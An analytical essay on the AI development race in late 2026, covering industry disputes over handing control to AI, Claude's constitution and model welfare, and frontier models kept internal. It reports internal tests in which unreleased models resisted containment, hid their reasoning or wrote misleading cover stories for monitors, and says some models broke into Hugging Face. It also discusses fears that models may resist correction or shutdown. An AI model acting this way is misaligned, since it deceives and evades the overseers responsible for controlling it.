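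Whether companies slow down also depends on the reward for finishing first. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, only profits that continue as long as there is no disaster. When Gan removes the prize from his model, the companies also slow down without a rule, and the takeoff period lasts 55 months. Caution similarly lasted better in Han's long races, because the final prize mattered little.

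Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about responses seems closer to current conditions. Frontier developers release models every few weeks, study each other's work and hire each other's staff, so they can often tell when a rival has sped up. Gan lists visible leads and changing strategies among the factors that could change his results.

But a takeoff like the one in Gan's scenario could leave too little time to respond. Progress in that scenario is slow at first and then very fast, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. A company that learned of a rival's sprint three months late would find out when the race was nearly over.

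## September to December 2026: are developers splitting into two paths?

The economists' models assume that every company wants the same prize. In the autumn of 2026, the companies' leaders began arguing in public about whether people should still make the important decisions once AI can make better ones. If the leaders really disagree, their companies might build different kinds of systems and have less reason to race each other.

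### Suleyman against Claude's constitution

On September 16, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) attacked Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Suleyman is certain that AIs are not conscious. He argues that a model trained to expect that it may be conscious would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people might then be unable to control it.

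The warning about control doesn't depend on the Microsoft AI chief's view of consciousness, because a model could learn to resist correction whether or not it has experiences. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that he also dismisses Claude's statements about its inner life as an "epistemic hall of mirrors" that reflects Anthropic's own assumptions. That is fair, but it applies equally to a model that Microsoft has trained to deny being conscious.

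Another passage Constantin quotes, which is more directly about control, lets Claude refuse work as a "conscientious objector", even when the work is for Anthropic. People can still do the refused work themselves or use another model, but a model that resists correction or shutdown interferes with their control over it. Anthropic accepts refusals but trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Suleyman fears that a model taught to refuse on grounds of conscience will also resist correction or shutdown. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the passages on welfare and conscience and one without, and comparing how often each tries to avoid being changed or stopped.

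Microsoft's answer is its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Suleyman's essay describes AI that follows instructions and pursues goals that people set. The code will not guide Microsoft's models until 2027, so nobody can yet compare its effects with those of Anthropic's constitution. Any commercial model has to refuse some requests, so a comparison would have to look at how and when each model refuses.

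The two companies' policies already differ in one small way. *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) describes how Anthropic banned customers in October from sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Suleyman said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable welfare measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his job, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*. The disagreement is real but makes very little difference to what a customer can do with either company's AI.

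### The "silent consensus"

On October 22 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He called this the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share it because they think this future is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published his essay *The Silent Consensus* on November 18, with a note that the views were his own.

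The writer Ruxandra Teslo had met the same resignation a few weeks after moving to San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), she quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI. Her estimate is a newcomer's impression, not a survey result, so it shows that the view is easy to find but doesn't establish how common it is.

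Leaders at Meta and OpenAI then opposed handing control to AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang did so while reflecting on a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned the United Nations Security Council in September about AI making decisions that people could no longer understand or control. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference in November (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

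### What Amodei has said

On November 25, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) presented these statements as criticism of Amodei's worldview and collected Amodei's remarks on handing work and decisions to AI.

| When | Subject | Amodei's remark |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The economy | In one possible future, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people |
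| November 2024 | Research | AI systems will lead research projects and give orders to people |
| February 2026 | Safety | Society will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI |
| February 2026 | Defence | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first |

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. His view of that was "mixed", because it could save many lives but might have to slow down in places to protect jobs or keep people in control of AI research.

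Most of the remarks in the table can be read as being about tasks, but the one about the economy cannot, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei raised it only as a possibility and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, so it does not contradict his denial. It does show how easily a task can become a form of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

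Commentators disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to a counterexample was a 2023 company slide, which he doubted had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing supports the opposite reading and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has also disowned the silent consensus. Amodei may well be sincere even if many of his employees disagree with him, and a company's products depend on both its leader and its employees.

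People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 purchasing decisions a day and its staff check 100 of them, or 10%. If a year later the agents make 20,000 a day and the staff still check 100, the share checked falls to 0.5%. The managers still have all their formal powers, but they would need 20 times as many checkers to review the same share of decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a similar outcome, in which people no longer understand the systems that run finance and politics.

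Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable plan to prevent this. He thinks once superintelligence exists, every known way of keeping people in charge would either collapse or lead to something worse than a handover, so the only real alternative is not to build it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He wants people to use AI to monitor AI, and to keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead of dangerous ones to contain them. But he thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path, and his plan needs a cap on the speed of progress that he does not know how to set.

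### Four ways the field could divide

Developers could split over what they build, who makes the final decisions, who may use their best models, or which country's rules they follow. Each kind of split would leave different evidence.

| Division | What would show that it is real |
|---|---|
| Kind of system | A company that could train a leading general model stops doing so and lives on systems for particular fields |
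| Final authority | Two companies sell AI for the same job, and only one of them lets people overrule it |
| Release | The gap between a company's internal models and its products grows over several generations |
| Country | Developers in one country keep to limits that developers in another do not accept |

No large developer meets the test for kind of system. Microsoft comes closest in what it says, but it trains general models and puts agents in Windows. Amodei applied a similar test when he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Suleyman agreed with his criticism of the slogans, but Microsoft is open to the same charge until it gives up a product or capability for the sake of control.

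The evidence for a division over authority comes mostly from what developers say. Altman and Amodei both reject government by AI, and both their companies are automating AI development. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September. OpenAI has met its target of an automated "research intern" and still hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the essay *machine organizations*. The two companies would differ in practice if one required a person to approve each important research decision and the other did not. Outsiders cannot currently see whether either does, but Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants companies to report to the government how much of their research they have automated.

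### Models that stay inside

The reports about unreleased models are the best evidence for any of the four divisions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their products, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

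The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But public events support part of their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Neither company denied having stronger internal models when it replied to Mills. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

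These reports do not yet show a lasting split, because every developer has models it has not finished testing. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos about two months after withholding the original. If the split were permanent, some models would never come out, or the gap would keep growing.

The capability gap between a company's internal and public models can grow even if the release delay does not. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, customers who wait three months for a model are 3.5 points behind the company's own researchers. If progress doubles in speed, the same wait leaves them seven points behind. An evaluator would therefore need to compare what the internal and public models can do, as well as when each became available.

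Anthropic and OpenAI are both considering keeping models in-house, so this would not put them on different paths. It would separate them from developers such as Moonshot, which lets anyone download its model. It could also blur the difference between open-ended and bounded systems. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which the most capable models stay inside the top companies and outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics or business. A drug company might buy a list of promising molecules without using the model that found them. It would be buying a bounded service from a developer running an open-ended system.

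Such an arrangement would guard against misuse but not against harm caused by the model itself. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Rivals would also have fewer products from which to judge each other's progress.

### A division between countries

The autumn's two agreements suggest that the United States and China could end up with different rules. No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord, and neither country joined the Paris Call. But different rules would not necessarily produce different kinds of AI. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's statement of November 30 that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their security. If both governments think so, each will want general systems from its own developers, and the two countries will race to build the same kind of AI.

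The American lead of several months is also too short to count as a separate path. A limit that one country's developers kept to while foreign rivals overtook them would be a better sign of a split. Testing could still become more similar in the United States and China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, lists a safety evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek by Concordia, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing.

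### What pulls developers together

Microsoft has financial ties to the companies it criticises. It owns a large share of OpenAI, has invested in Anthropic and pays to use Anthropic's models. In June Suleyman said he wanted to eliminate those payments. Until he does, some of Microsoft's customers will be using a model trained on the constitution he calls dangerous, and Microsoft will profit if that model sells.

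Staff carry methods and beliefs from one laboratory to another, as Leike did. The laboratories also share technical problems. If reading a model's reasoning stops working as a safety check at one laboratory, it will probably stop working at others that train their models the same way.

Automated research may be the strongest pressure on developers to join the race. If AI speeds up a laboratory's work as much as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, a rival that keeps people in every step could fall behind on any product that depends on a strong general model, including a medical one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that organisations "converge to bringing it about faster" whatever their original goal, because betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades. He was generalising from a past in which people could still correct a machine's mistakes, but his claim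 describes well how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed since their founding.

### What could hold them apart

Law would divide developers only if it treated different kinds of system differently. California and the European Union already have rules for frontier developers, but a rule that applies equally to every powerful model tends to make companies more alike. A law would give companies a reason to specialise if it allowed a medical system onto the market after tests in medicine, but required a general agent to pass tests in every field where it might do harm.

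Liability could do the same. Suppose a bounded tool has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and a general agent has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, the expected cost would be $10 million a year for the tool and $1 billion for the agent. The agent would have to earn $990 million a year more to be the better investment. This works only if the developer can afford the damages and a court still exists to enforce payment, so it would not work for a disaster that killed everyone.

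Public opinion has so far changed what companies say more than what they sell. Williams writes that handing power to AI is extremely unpopular. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who may run for president, argued that God gave people dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. The poll is weak evidence of demand for bounded systems, because people with both views could still prefer a general assistant to a specialised one.

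Specialised markets are more promising, and Microsoft's medical model with the Mayo Clinic will be an early test. Government contracts have already separated Anthropic from OpenAI commercially, but the dispute over those contracts was about who may limit the military's use of a model, and both companies sell general models.

### Who signed what

If developers were settling into two camps, the signatures on the autumn's agreements ought to show it.

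| Company | Stated strategy | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General AI, with shared limits on superintelligence | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI, with some tasks left to it | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Bounded systems under human control | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | A personal superintelligence that each user directs | Signed | Did not sign |
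| Google | General AI | Signed | Did not sign |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, although their leaders took opposite sides on a handover. Microsoft and Meta both say people should keep final authority, but each signed only one agreement, and they chose different ones. Meta and Google made the same choices despite describing different goals. The companies' relations with the American and French governments may explain the pattern better than their strategies do.

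A third document, from early December, grouped the developers differently again. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined four other technology companies and the American government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz connects the statement to recent advances in breaking codes. The companies could agree easily because they all depend on secure networks and none would fall behind a rival by upgrading. They would find it much harder to agree on a limit on AI capability, because the leading company would give up more than the others.

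### What each outcome would require

In principle, the developers could all build open-ended systems, split into lasting separate tracks, or accept limits that bind them all.

All developers would probably converge on open-ended systems if general models kept beating specialised ones at specialised work, buyers were willing to let agents work unsupervised, and no law made general systems more expensive to sell. Automated research would speed this up. Companies could keep promising human control, because the promise commits them to little while nobody defines it. An early sign would be Microsoft dropping its limits on subject area and autonomy, or finding that customers preferred a rival's general agent even in medicine.

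For the division to last, a developer of bounded systems would need strong underlying models that did not come from an open-ended rival, or a contract that the rival could not cancel. It would also need customers who stayed when general models improved, and investors who did not expect a share of the profits from superintelligence. Its limits would have to stay in place after the people who set them left. Suleyman's promise to oppose welfare measures covers only his own time at Microsoft, and OpenAI's history shows how much a company's principles can change in a decade.

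Such a split might slow the race, but customers of the careful companies would still be exposed to whatever the others released or lost control of.

Common limits would need a measure that companies accept, inspectors who can check it, a penalty for breaking the rules and some way of including China. Inspection is the furthest along. Anthropic is working with embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow them in some form. If OpenAI was following Anthropic's lead, that also supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top.

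OpenAI has also proposed a measure for the limits that Altman and Brockman want on superintelligence. Its statement refers to perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability is one in four, the perplexity is 4, so a lower score is better. A regulator could set a score that no company's model may go below until the company shows that its safeguards are ready.

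One advantage of perplexity is that a company can calculate it before turning a model into a product. But OpenAI measures it on base models, before the training that teaches them to reason and act. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do, so a company could obey the limit while making its agents much more capable. Language models also already predict text better than people do, so the score does not show how a model compares with people at anything else. Still, a flawed measure can slow one stage of development, so Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, was too harsh when he called the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

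No forecaster appears to have published odds on these three outcomes. The closest forecasts concern their timing. The AI Futures Project has estimated when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than their AI, and its median estimates range from 2027 to 2030. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher falls in the same period. If those dates are roughly right, Microsoft will have used its code to guide its models for at most a few years before it has to decide whether people still need to approve the AI's research.
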